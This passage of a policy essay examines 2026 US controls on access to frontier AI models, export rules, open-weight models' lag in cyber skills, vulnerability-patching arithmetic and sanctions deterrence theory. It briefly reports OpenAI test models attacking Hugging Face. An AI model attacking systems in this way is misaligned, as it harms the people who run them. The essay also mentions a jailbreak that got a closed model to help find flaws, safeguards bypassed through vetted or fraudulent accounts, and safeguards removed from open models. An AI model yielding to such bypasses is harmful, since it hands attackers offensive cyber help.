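OpenAI went through a version of this process before the framework existed. On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce letter, it previewed GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners instead of releasing it to the public. The company said it had done this at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the announcement as "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Axios reported that OpenAI had called the government's reviews unsustainable. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch.

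*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, treats these events as proof that the review is voluntary in name only. The think tank opposes the administration on most issues, but Altman's message supports its claim here, because a company does not usually call its own free choice bad news. The review still differs from a licence, since OpenAI broke no law by planning an open launch and waited twelve days, well under the 30 in the order. If a developer refused the review and released its model anyway, the outcome would show how much these differences matter.

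In early August officials finished the framework and showed it to the companies taking part. They did not publish it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that they had no plans to. The executive order keeps the test of cyber skills classified but does not require secrecy for the rest. What outsiders know comes mostly from people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, they described these terms:

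- A covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. The framework has no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of the risks.
- Open models are excluded, and nothing in the framework restricts them after release.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, only some employees can use it, and detailed logs record who did.
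- Officials from several agencies carry out the review together.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions. This saves reviewers from testing something that will change, but they see a model only after the company has paid to build it, which gives the company a strong reason to press for a quick answer.

Excluding open models is an odd way to catch dangerous capabilities, since nobody can recall an open model once it has been released. It makes more sense as a way to manage the few American companies that keep their best models closed. Staff from the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive favours open models, took part in the meetings.

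### The September accord

On 29 September several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Like the framework, the accord is a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the term without changing the legal definition (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).

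Reuters reported that, under deadlines set on 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An audit could show whether a company guards its models as carefully as it claims, but these deadlines don't determine which customers may use those models.

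### Who picks the trusted partners?

Before June 2026, developers decided who got access. Since then, the government has had a say in at least two ways, one of which was Lutnick's list of 26 June. Its exemption depended on a person's employer, so an Indian engineer could use Mythos 5 at a listed American bank but not at a bank in Mumbai. The list lost its legal force four days later, when Lutnick withdrew the controls.

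The executive order instead has the developer and the government select partners together, but it does not specify who decides if they disagree. It also directs agencies to help smaller defenders, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to covered models where appropriate. However, the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a hospital left off the list could not sue under it.

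The White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July. Under the order, the Treasury was to form the clearinghouse with help from the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agencies, and companies could join voluntarily. The order gave it purely practical tasks: to coordinate searches for software flaws so that organisations did not duplicate each other's work, to confirm the flaws they found, and to decide which patches were most urgent. Someone has to do this work when thousands of new flaws arrive at once, as they did under Project Glasswing.

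That description does not include approving a company's customers, the role The Next Web reported and the White House denied. Both accounts could be accurate if officials formally approve no one but developers avoid giving access to anyone officials have objected to. Anthropic had already seen what could follow such an objection when it added partners the administration did not trust.

The companies still appear to run the day-to-day selection. Under Anthropic's access tiers of October 2026, security teams can apply to Anthropic rather than to the government. It is unclear from outside how such an application relates to the government's own list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described how little companies understood the programme and called membership perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A bank that wants to check its systems before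 criminals get a comparable model has no published list of requirements to meet.

### Allied governments

Foreign governments have even less information to work with. The June order cut off Project Glasswing's foreign members, and Lutnick's list of 26 June restored access only for American institutions. Albergotti and Smith reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

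The question came up on 17 June, five days after the order and while the models were still offline, when Trump met the leaders of the other G7 countries and several partner states at Évian in France. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined them. If the leaders reached any understanding about access to American models, it did not produce a clear rule. In August, Axios reported that it was still unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner under the new framework. The EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

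In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking in October whether the framework allows developers to share covered models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so he is not an independent source on the licensing dispute, but here he is only noting that the rules are secret.

Britain has one advantage over most allies: its AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 before release and has since tested OpenAI's strongest public models, so British officials can learn early what a new model can do. But an institute that spends a few days attacking a model's safeguards can only warn hospitals about the danger. The hospitals may still have to wait before they can use the model defensively, to look for flaws in their own systems.

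### The November rule on chips

In November 2026 Commerce issued a rule on "remote access" that is easy to confuse with the June order, but it concerns chips, not models. American rules already restricted shipping advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in another country and use them over the internet. BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a way to stop this.

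The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster, a company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if those companies' ultimate parent is based in one of these countries, even if their own headquarters are elsewhere.

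The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much calculation a chip can do. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has just under 16,000 units, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

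The rule is aimed at customers like a Chinese company that rents a thousand H100s in Malaysia to train its own model. It is not aimed at a Chinese company that sends questions to an American model, even one running on the same kind of chip, because that company is buying answers rather than computing power. Anthropic already keeps its products out of China, but it does so by choice, through its own terms.

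The rule also bears on the legal argument about the June letter. BIS attached the licence to the physical chips, when they are shipped or change hands, and made it depend on how their owner will use them. This approach fits the three cloud opinions, since BIS did not have to declare that renting a chip over the internet is an export, and it did not do so. The rule is not a full concession, because Morrison Foerster says the bureau also made contestable claims about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements. Still, when the department had time to write a rule, it chose a firmer legal footing than Lutnick had used in June.

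The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than Commerce, wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the bureau's press release. The Treasury also leads the work on the clearinghouse and the voluntary framework. Commerce has the statutory power over exports and issues the orders in its name, but by the end of 2026 other parts of the administration were making much of the policy.

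### Published powers in the EU and China

The European Union set out its powers over general-purpose models in the AI Act of 2024. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand a developer's technical documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline, and mention the fines for misleading answers.

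Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a risk that could affect the whole Union. The Commission can require access through the model's ordinary online interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. If the evaluation raises serious concern, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allowed the Commission to use these powers from 2 August 2026.

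On paper, the EU's legal powers go further than Executive Order 14409, because a developer that sells in Europe cannot refuse to comply. But they only help the EU examine a model or keep it off the market, not force an American company to supply one. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, the Commission had no legal basis for ordering the company to restore access for European users such as hospitals.

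China restricts both the AI services that companies offer the public and the technologies they transfer abroad. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Chinese regulators are mainly concerned with what the model might say, while the American review covers its ability to break into computer systems. For exports, China keeps a catalogue of restricted technologies that companies may not transfer abroad without permission. In August 2020, while the Chinese company ByteDance was under American pressure to sell TikTok's business in the United States, the government added algorithms that recommend content to users, which gave it a say in the sale.

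China's Export Control Law, which took effect in December 2020, covers services as well as goods and technology. It also allows the government to impose temporary controls, for up to two years at a time, on items that are not on any control list. Chinese officials who wanted to stop foreigners from using a model on Chinese servers would therefore have a clearer legal text to cite than Lutnick had. But they would gain much less from blocking access if the developer had already published the model's weights, as several of China's leading AI companies do.

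## Can a restriction keep a capability from adversaries?

The US government can order Anthropic to cut off a customer, but it cannot stop Moonshot AI from publishing a model in Beijing. Restricting American models therefore keeps a capability from an adversary only until the adversary gets it some other way. Its value depends on how long that takes and how much defenders repair in the meantime.

### Five routes around a restriction

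An adversary can pose as a permitted user by opening an account under a false name, setting up a front company, or buying access from a reseller that does not ask who its customers are. Developers respond with identity checks and, for their strongest models, with lists of vetted organisations. But vetting also makes a false identity more valuable. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyber tasks. The safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for an ordinary user, but blocked none for an account in the Red Team tier, which is for vetted teams that attack systems with the owner's permission. With that account, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as with no safeguards. An impostor who passed the vetting would get the same help.

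The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 used ordinary commercial accounts, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that nationality rules are hard to enforce on individual accounts. Evidence of scale is better for distillation, which also relies on false accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures are Anthropic's own, and they do not show how much the exchanges improved the three companies' models.

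Developers can make distillation harder by limiting how many questions a customer may ask, watching for suspicious patterns and banning the accounts behind them. On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy promised to help American developers share information with each other, detect unauthorised copying and work out how to curb it. Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) calls this the first major US response to the industry's complaints. Sharing information is useful because a group that one company bans can move to another.

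An adversary that stole a model's weights would have the whole capability permanently, and the developer could no longer enforce safeguards on that copy. Secure storage makes theft harder, and partners who have only remote access hold no copy to leak. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. There is little public evidence of states stealing weights from frontier developers, but a state that succeeded would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

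Other developers can also build the capability themselves. Limits on chip exports slow them down but do not stop them, because developers keep learning to do more with the same computers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching today's model in two years would take an eighth of the computing power. American competitors were faster than that. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on some tests in the same month, April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network.

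No one can recall an open-weight model once it is released, and users can remove its safeguards, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. Only a government with authority over the developer could prevent the release, and the leading open-weight developers are Chinese.

The American framework for reviewing new models excludes open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* lists other measures US officials have considered, such as trade restrictions that would cut off American access to Chinese models, or a rule making American companies that host them liable for security breaches. These measures would limit how Americans use Chinese models, but a hacking group elsewhere could still use them.

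### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are only slightly behind closed models in general ability. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and compares the dates on which open and closed models reach the same score. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models lagged by about three months on average. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, The Next Web reported that it matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Fable 5 had come out five weeks earlier, but a single benchmark is weak evidence that the overall gap was that short. David Sacks, who had defended the June order, called the result "concerning" and warned that the United States could lose the AI race by bogging itself down with rules.

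The gap is wider for hacking. In July 2026 AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and matched each open model to the closed model it most resembled. It also compared them on The Last Ones. The table also includes results for Kimi K3, which AISI tested with the American testing body CAISI. AISI published those results on 23 July and updated them on 12 August.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closest closed model | Lag |
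|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Roughly 3 to 5 months |
| Full exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine | Kimi K3 | None of the leading US models | Not yet closed |

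AISI estimates that the overall lag in cyber skills is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It is more confident in the estimates based on short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks to test on. For The Last Ones, AISI estimated Kimi K3's lag by comparing the models' average progress. K3 reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 16 for Opus 4.6 and step 22 for Mythos Preview. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts.

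K3 did much worse at building exploits. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 per cent, but never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain this weakness, which is plausible because a company can copy only the answers it receives, and Anthropic and OpenAI block most requests for exploits. If so, their safeguards also slow down copying. But K3 may just not be good enough yet at the hardest tasks.

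These comparisons favour the closed models in one respect, because UK AISI and CAISI tested them with their safeguards off. K3 attempted attacks even with the safeguards its users get. Someone without approved access might therefore get more help from K3 than from a more capable model that refuses. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released K3's weights under a custom licence, so anyone with enough hardware can now run it.

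Open-weight models can also be cheap to use. AISI estimates that a long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could pay for about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, although V4-Pro made less progress in each.

The July measurements may already be out of date. AISI warned that they were not a forecast of how soon open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. OpenAI's GPT-6 models have since solved AISI's harder network, Zero Energy, so the gap may have widened again.

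### What a few months are worth

If an equivalent open-weight model is released *m* months after a closed one, restricting the closed model keeps the capability from adversaries for at most *m* months. The delay is shorter if an adversary steals the weights or gets in through a false account before then. In June, Amazon's jailbreak got a closed model to help find flaws. If Anthropic's tests are right, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could already find the same flaws, so *m* was about zero for that help.

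The value of the lead depends on what defenders repair before it ends. Suppose they find flaws at a steady rate throughout a lead of *L* days, and each repair takes *d* days, from the discovery of the flaw until users have installed the fix. Flaws that defenders find in the last *d* days will still be open when the lead ends. If *L* is longer than *d*, then:

share repaired in time = (*L* − *d*) / *L*

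If the lead is shorter than the repair time, defenders finish nothing before it ends.

We can estimate *d* from published figures. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. Users then have to install the patch. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. If those 87 days are the time users take to install a patch, *d* is 101 days. AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months gives a lead of about 120 to 210 days.

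| Lead | Repaired if *d* is 101 days | Repaired if users install patches twice as fast (*d* = 58 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 16% | 52% |
| 7 months | 52% | 72% |

With a four-month lead, halving the installation time helps as much as extending the lead by three months. A reduction of that size may be possible. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that average repair times fell by roughly 47 per cent in 2025 as AI-driven scanning spread.

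The example is crude, since it adds an average to a median from a different set of flaws, and Moody's 87 days may already include some of the time spent writing patches. It also leaves out the weeks or months a flaw can wait before anyone checks and reports it, so its results are too optimistic. However, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of flaws, so defenders who repair the most dangerous ones first could prevent more harm than the percentages indicate.

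Publishing a patch can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) tracked 332 exploited flaws and found that attackers used 36 per cent of them within a day of publication and 85 per cent within 30 days. A company that takes 87 days to install a patch could be exposed for weeks, even if the software's developer fixed the flaw during the lead.

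The period for which software flaws stay secret is also getting shorter. Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, reports that Google's team for finding unknown flaws will shorten this period to 30 days in 2028. The deadline pushes developers to write patches quickly, but attackers will benefit whenever developers miss it.

### The case that withdrawal hurts defenders more

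The example assumes that defenders keep the model while adversaries go without it. The June order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from defenders too, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that attackers keep near-frontier tools whatever a government does, through open-weight models or ordinary accounts. A country that depends on foreign models can therefore lose the best tools for defence while its attackers keep tools that are nearly as good. Woodward and Rogoyski compare such a country to an underfunded organisation with old computer systems, which faces better-equipped attackers but cannot use AI defences itself.

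Security experts made a similar argument while the models were offline. On 14 June Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. It had more than 40 signatures by that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). SC Media later counted 126 signatories, including at least 26 current and former heads of security and 21 chief executives.

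The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They argued that the jailbreak only let people use Fable 5 to review code for security problems, which they could already do with other public models. They wanted the government to base its rules on scientific evidence, make them through a democratic process, and restrict models only as far as public safety required.

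Stamos told Axios that Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real, seemed to have alarmed officials. Attackers can build on one, but defenders also use it to understand what to fix. He said only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. He also believed that China was using and stockpiling flaws, and called it "absolutely foolish" to shut down the best American tools at that moment.

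Zack Korman, who co-founded the security start-up Embroidery, said that statements in the letter "contradict each other". Its arguments are in tension. If other models were as good as Fable 5, defenders could switch to them and lost little in June, but if Fable 5 was much better, attackers lost something too. Korman also pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway. Davi Ottenheimer, a security expert who opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down a threat they had earlier emphasised.

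Still, a cut-off can hurt defenders more than attackers even when the alternatives are equally good. A bank may have to test and approve a new model before letting it read the bank's code, and an attacker does not have to. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses that had built the withdrawn models into their work had to stop mid-task.

An interruption of less than three weeks probably did little lasting damage to the security of ordinary Fable 5 users. The loss was more serious for vetted users of Mythos 5, which was much better at the hardest tasks than the Claude models still available. Open-weight models can be a partial substitute. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used some to help fend off the OpenAI test models that attacked it in July.

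### The reply from restricted access

Supporters of restriction can reply that its purpose is to give vetted defenders a short lead. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies wrote that organisations had a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", which they expected to last only months.

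This reply holds only if enough defenders get access. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Project Glasswing had about 200 members at the time.

Those members found many flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release. Anthropic itself used the model to find a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices. The flaw, which the library's maintainers have patched, would have let an attacker run a convincing fake website for a bank.

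By October the totals were much larger. The Hacker News reports that Glasswing members verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were serious. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some members had answered its survey. The totals include verified flaws whether or not anyone has fixed them.

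Outsiders can check progress best for open-source software, where Anthropic (2026) publishes its own running totals. On 2 November they stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. In May, they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported, or 14 per cent. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because the usual 90 days for a repair had only begun. The two percentages cover different sets of flaws, but they don't show repairs catching up. Some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down.

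The security researcher Bruce Schneier had complained about the low number of patches months earlier. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic said that publishing the details before users had installed the patches would put those users at risk.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company, found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of individual findings. Anthropic's running totals give 629. It is unclear why the figures differ, but even the higher one is small. Garrity also linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but one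 would also expect few exploited flaws if defenders had repaired the important ones in time.

Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of the findings it had reviewed were real, because so many turned out to be duplicates. Part of the discrepancy comes from Anthropic's definition, which counts a flaw as real even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainers decide not to fix it. The percentage therefore measures the model's accuracy rather than the usefulness of its reports.

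Maintainers who check the reports themselves can have a worse experience. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

These figures are a poor measure of what Glasswing's corporate members fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that when companies such as Microsoft or Cisco repair their own software, the fixes do not appear in Anthropic's public list. Companies can also work faster on their own code than volunteers can on shared projects. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a model that was already public. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos Preview found much that public models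 missed. But a few months' lead helps mainly those who can repair what they find, and many companies also depend on open-source software whose maintainers cannot keep up.

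## Does the power to withdraw a capability deter?

In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, showing that it could withdraw a working AI model from people in other countries. It is less clear whether that power changes anyone's behaviour. Economists and political scientists have studied the question for eighty years, mostly in trade, finance and nuclear technology.

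### How dependence becomes leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of how trade gives one country power over another in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that trade strengthens a country by bringing in useful goods and by giving it influence over partners who would suffer if the trade stopped. That influence depends on how much the partner gains from the trade and how hard it would be for the partner to find other buyers and suppliers. His main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By 1938 Germany was buying more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's trade, so ending the trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany.

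Hirschman was thinking of pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, look at networks, such as the internet or SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. Large networks tend to develop hubs with far more connections than other points. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and shut others out, the chokepoint effect.

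To monitor others through a hub or cut them off from it, a state needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could together monitor financial messages and exclude countries from the messaging system. On the internet, the US government could make American companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off. Frontier AI was in a similar position until June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export-control law to cut off access. Lawyers still dispute whether the law allows this.

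Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI with one change, making the hub a handful of products and the cloud computers that run them. This affects leverage because a bank needs SWIFT to reach the other banks that use it, but a hospital gets much the same help from Fable 5 whether or not any other hospital has it. Drezner (2020) points out in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that a country can leave a two-way relationship more easily than a whole network. In this respect, an AI customer is more like Hirschman's Bulgaria than a bank expelled from SWIFT, and its vulnerability depends mainly on how soon it can find another supplier.

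Drezner also doubts that controlling a hub makes coercion succeed. Control makes coercion easier to try, because the state needs no help from allies and its rivals struggle to build a replacement. But targets still give in for the same reasons as under ordinary sanctions, and are more likely to do so when the demands are clear and neither side expects much future conflict. During Trump's first term, American financial sanctions did not win concessions from Iran or Venezuela, although threats to punish foreign companies that dealt with sanctioned countries worked on European allies. The administration also unintentionally put the Russian aluminium company Rusal and the Chinese telecoms company ZTE at risk of bankruptcy.

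According to Drezner, a hub is a fragile source of power if a new invention could replace it, but a more durable one if competitors must first invest enormous sums. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. Training a leading model is very expensive, but an open-weight model that can do most of the same tasks may appear a few months later.

### What a threat is worth

The American economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) why the ability to hurt people is not enough to influence them. "One more step and I shoot" deters people only if they also believe "And if you stop I won't." Those who expect to be shot anyway have no reason to stop. Schelling also thought compellence, or using threats to make someone act, was usually harder than deterrence, because the target has to give way visibly and the side making the threat has to say how much would be enough.

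A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, combines Schelling's point with Hirschman's. Suppose a country's hospitals, banks and ministries get *v* = $10 million of value a month from a foreign AI model and would need *T* = 12 months to replace it. The supplying state wants the country to drop a planned law. If the country refuses, the chance of a cut-off is *p*. The supplier might cut it off even if it complies, with chance *q*.

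Defiance has an expected cost of *p* × *v* × *T*. Compliance costs *C*, the price of giving up the law, plus *q* × *v* × *T*. The country therefore does better by complying if:

*C* < (*p* − *q*) × *v* × *T*

The right-hand side is the most that the threat can make the country give up.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | *T* (months) | Worth of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier rarely cuts off those who comply | 0.5 | 0.05 | 12 | $54 million |
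| The supplier often cuts off those who comply | 0.5 | 0.4 | 12 | $12 million |
| The same, but it punishes defiance more often | 0.85 | 0.4 | 12 | $54 million |
| It rarely cuts off those who comply, but a substitute takes only three months | 0.5 | 0.05 | 3 | $13.5 million |

If dropping the law would cost $30 million and the supplier punishes defiance half the time, the country should comply when *q*, the probability of being cut off despite complying, is 0.05. It should refuse when *q* is 0.4, even though it depends on the model just as much. Arbitrary cut-offs therefore weaken the threat. With *q* at 0.4, the supplier would have to punish defiance 85 per cent of the time to make the threat as strong as it was at 0.05.

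In the model, a cut-off lasts until the user has found a replacement, but the June order kept Fable 5 offline for only about 18 days, or 0.6 of a month. With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.05, the threat of such a short interruption would be worth only $2.7 million. This figure is probably too low, since the first days are likely to be the worst for a hospital with no substitute ready. The model also leaves out the fear that giving in once will invite further demands. Including that fear would raise *C*.

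### Sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes

Some of the best evidence on threats of withdrawal comes from American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In the mid-1970s Congress began to pass laws requiring the government to cut aid to countries that took certain steps towards a bomb. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) tested whether this threat worked. Miller analysed a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, compiled a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail.

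Miller found that after the late 1970s the threat deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes. In his doctoral thesis (2014), he credits this effect with most of the decline in the number of countries seeking the bomb. His later book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), measures dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country.

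The sanctions that the United States imposed mostly failed. In their review of the book, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) report that sanctions succeeded in 3 of 22 cases where a programme had already started. The failures included South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

The two findings are compatible. Leaders with the most to lose from sanctions do not start a programme, so their countries never appear on a list of those sanctioned. Leaders who start one anyway have usually decided that the bomb is worth being sanctioned for. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, compares this with speeding fines, which also affect the drivers who slow down and never get a ticket.

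Sanctions can still work once imposed if the government did not expect them or underestimated the harm they would do. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, and both gave in.

The threat's share of the credit is hard to determine. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and a group of supplier countries tightened their controls on nuclear exports later in the decade. Miller controlled for treaty membership and found a similar pattern. But Fuhrmann notes that the treaty's existence may have changed the behaviour of all countries, and that its effects are difficult to separate from those of laws passed a few years later. Another reviewer, Andrew Coe, argues that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which cooperated with the United States to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

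The research also supports Schelling on assurances. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the American think tank CNAS, Miller argues that threats deter only if governments believe they can avoid punishment by complying. He lists several governments that limited their nuclear programmes and suffered anyway. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but the sanctions stayed and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and in 2011 the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its leader, Muammar Qaddafi. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran despite evidence that Iran was keeping to its nuclear agreement. In the model, each of these decisions raised *q* for the next government the United States threatened.

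Nuclear sanctions are an imperfect guide to AI, mainly because the stakes were much higher. South Korea risked losing the American military support that protected it from the North, and no AI model is yet worth that much to any country.

### Why successful threats are hard to see

Miller's argument is a special case of one about sanctions in general. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that a government should concede before sanctions begin if it would rather concede than suffer them. Most successes should therefore come from threats alone, and a researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will find mostly failures.

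*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) describes a database of 1,412 cases that researchers built to study threats as well as imposed sanctions. In 567 cases, or 40 per cent, a state threatened sanctions but never imposed them. The United States was the main sender in a little over 48 per cent of all cases. Morgan (2025) writes in *Sanction threats* that sanctions appear much more useful when researchers look at threats.

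Even this database misses some threats that worked. It counts a law that threatens sanctions against any country that tests a nuclear device only after a country breaks it, so it leaves out any country that wanted a bomb but held back for fear of sanctions. Morgan and colleagues sensibly chose this rule because most such standing threats are irrelevant, and counting them all would vastly overstate how well threats work.

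The June order would not qualify for the database because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked nothing of any country. The database counts a measure as a sanction only if it targets a country and tries to change that country's policy.

Threats may work for reasons other than the calculation in the inequality above. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, tested a well-known model of sanctions as bargaining. In the model, the sender does not know whether its target is weak and would give in to sanctions, or tough and would not. A weak target may hold out, hoping to seem tough, so the sender must impose sanctions often enough to discourage bluffing.

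Suppose that a weak target gains *B* if it gets away with defiance and loses *K* if it suffers a short period of sanctions. It is indifferent between conceding and bluffing when the sender imposes sanctions with probability *B* / (*B* + *K*). If *B* and *K* are both 10, this probability is one half. If *K* rises to 30, it falls to a quarter. In the model, senders therefore impose the most painful sanctions less often. A target that holds out against a very painful threat is probably tough, so punishing it is unlikely to work.

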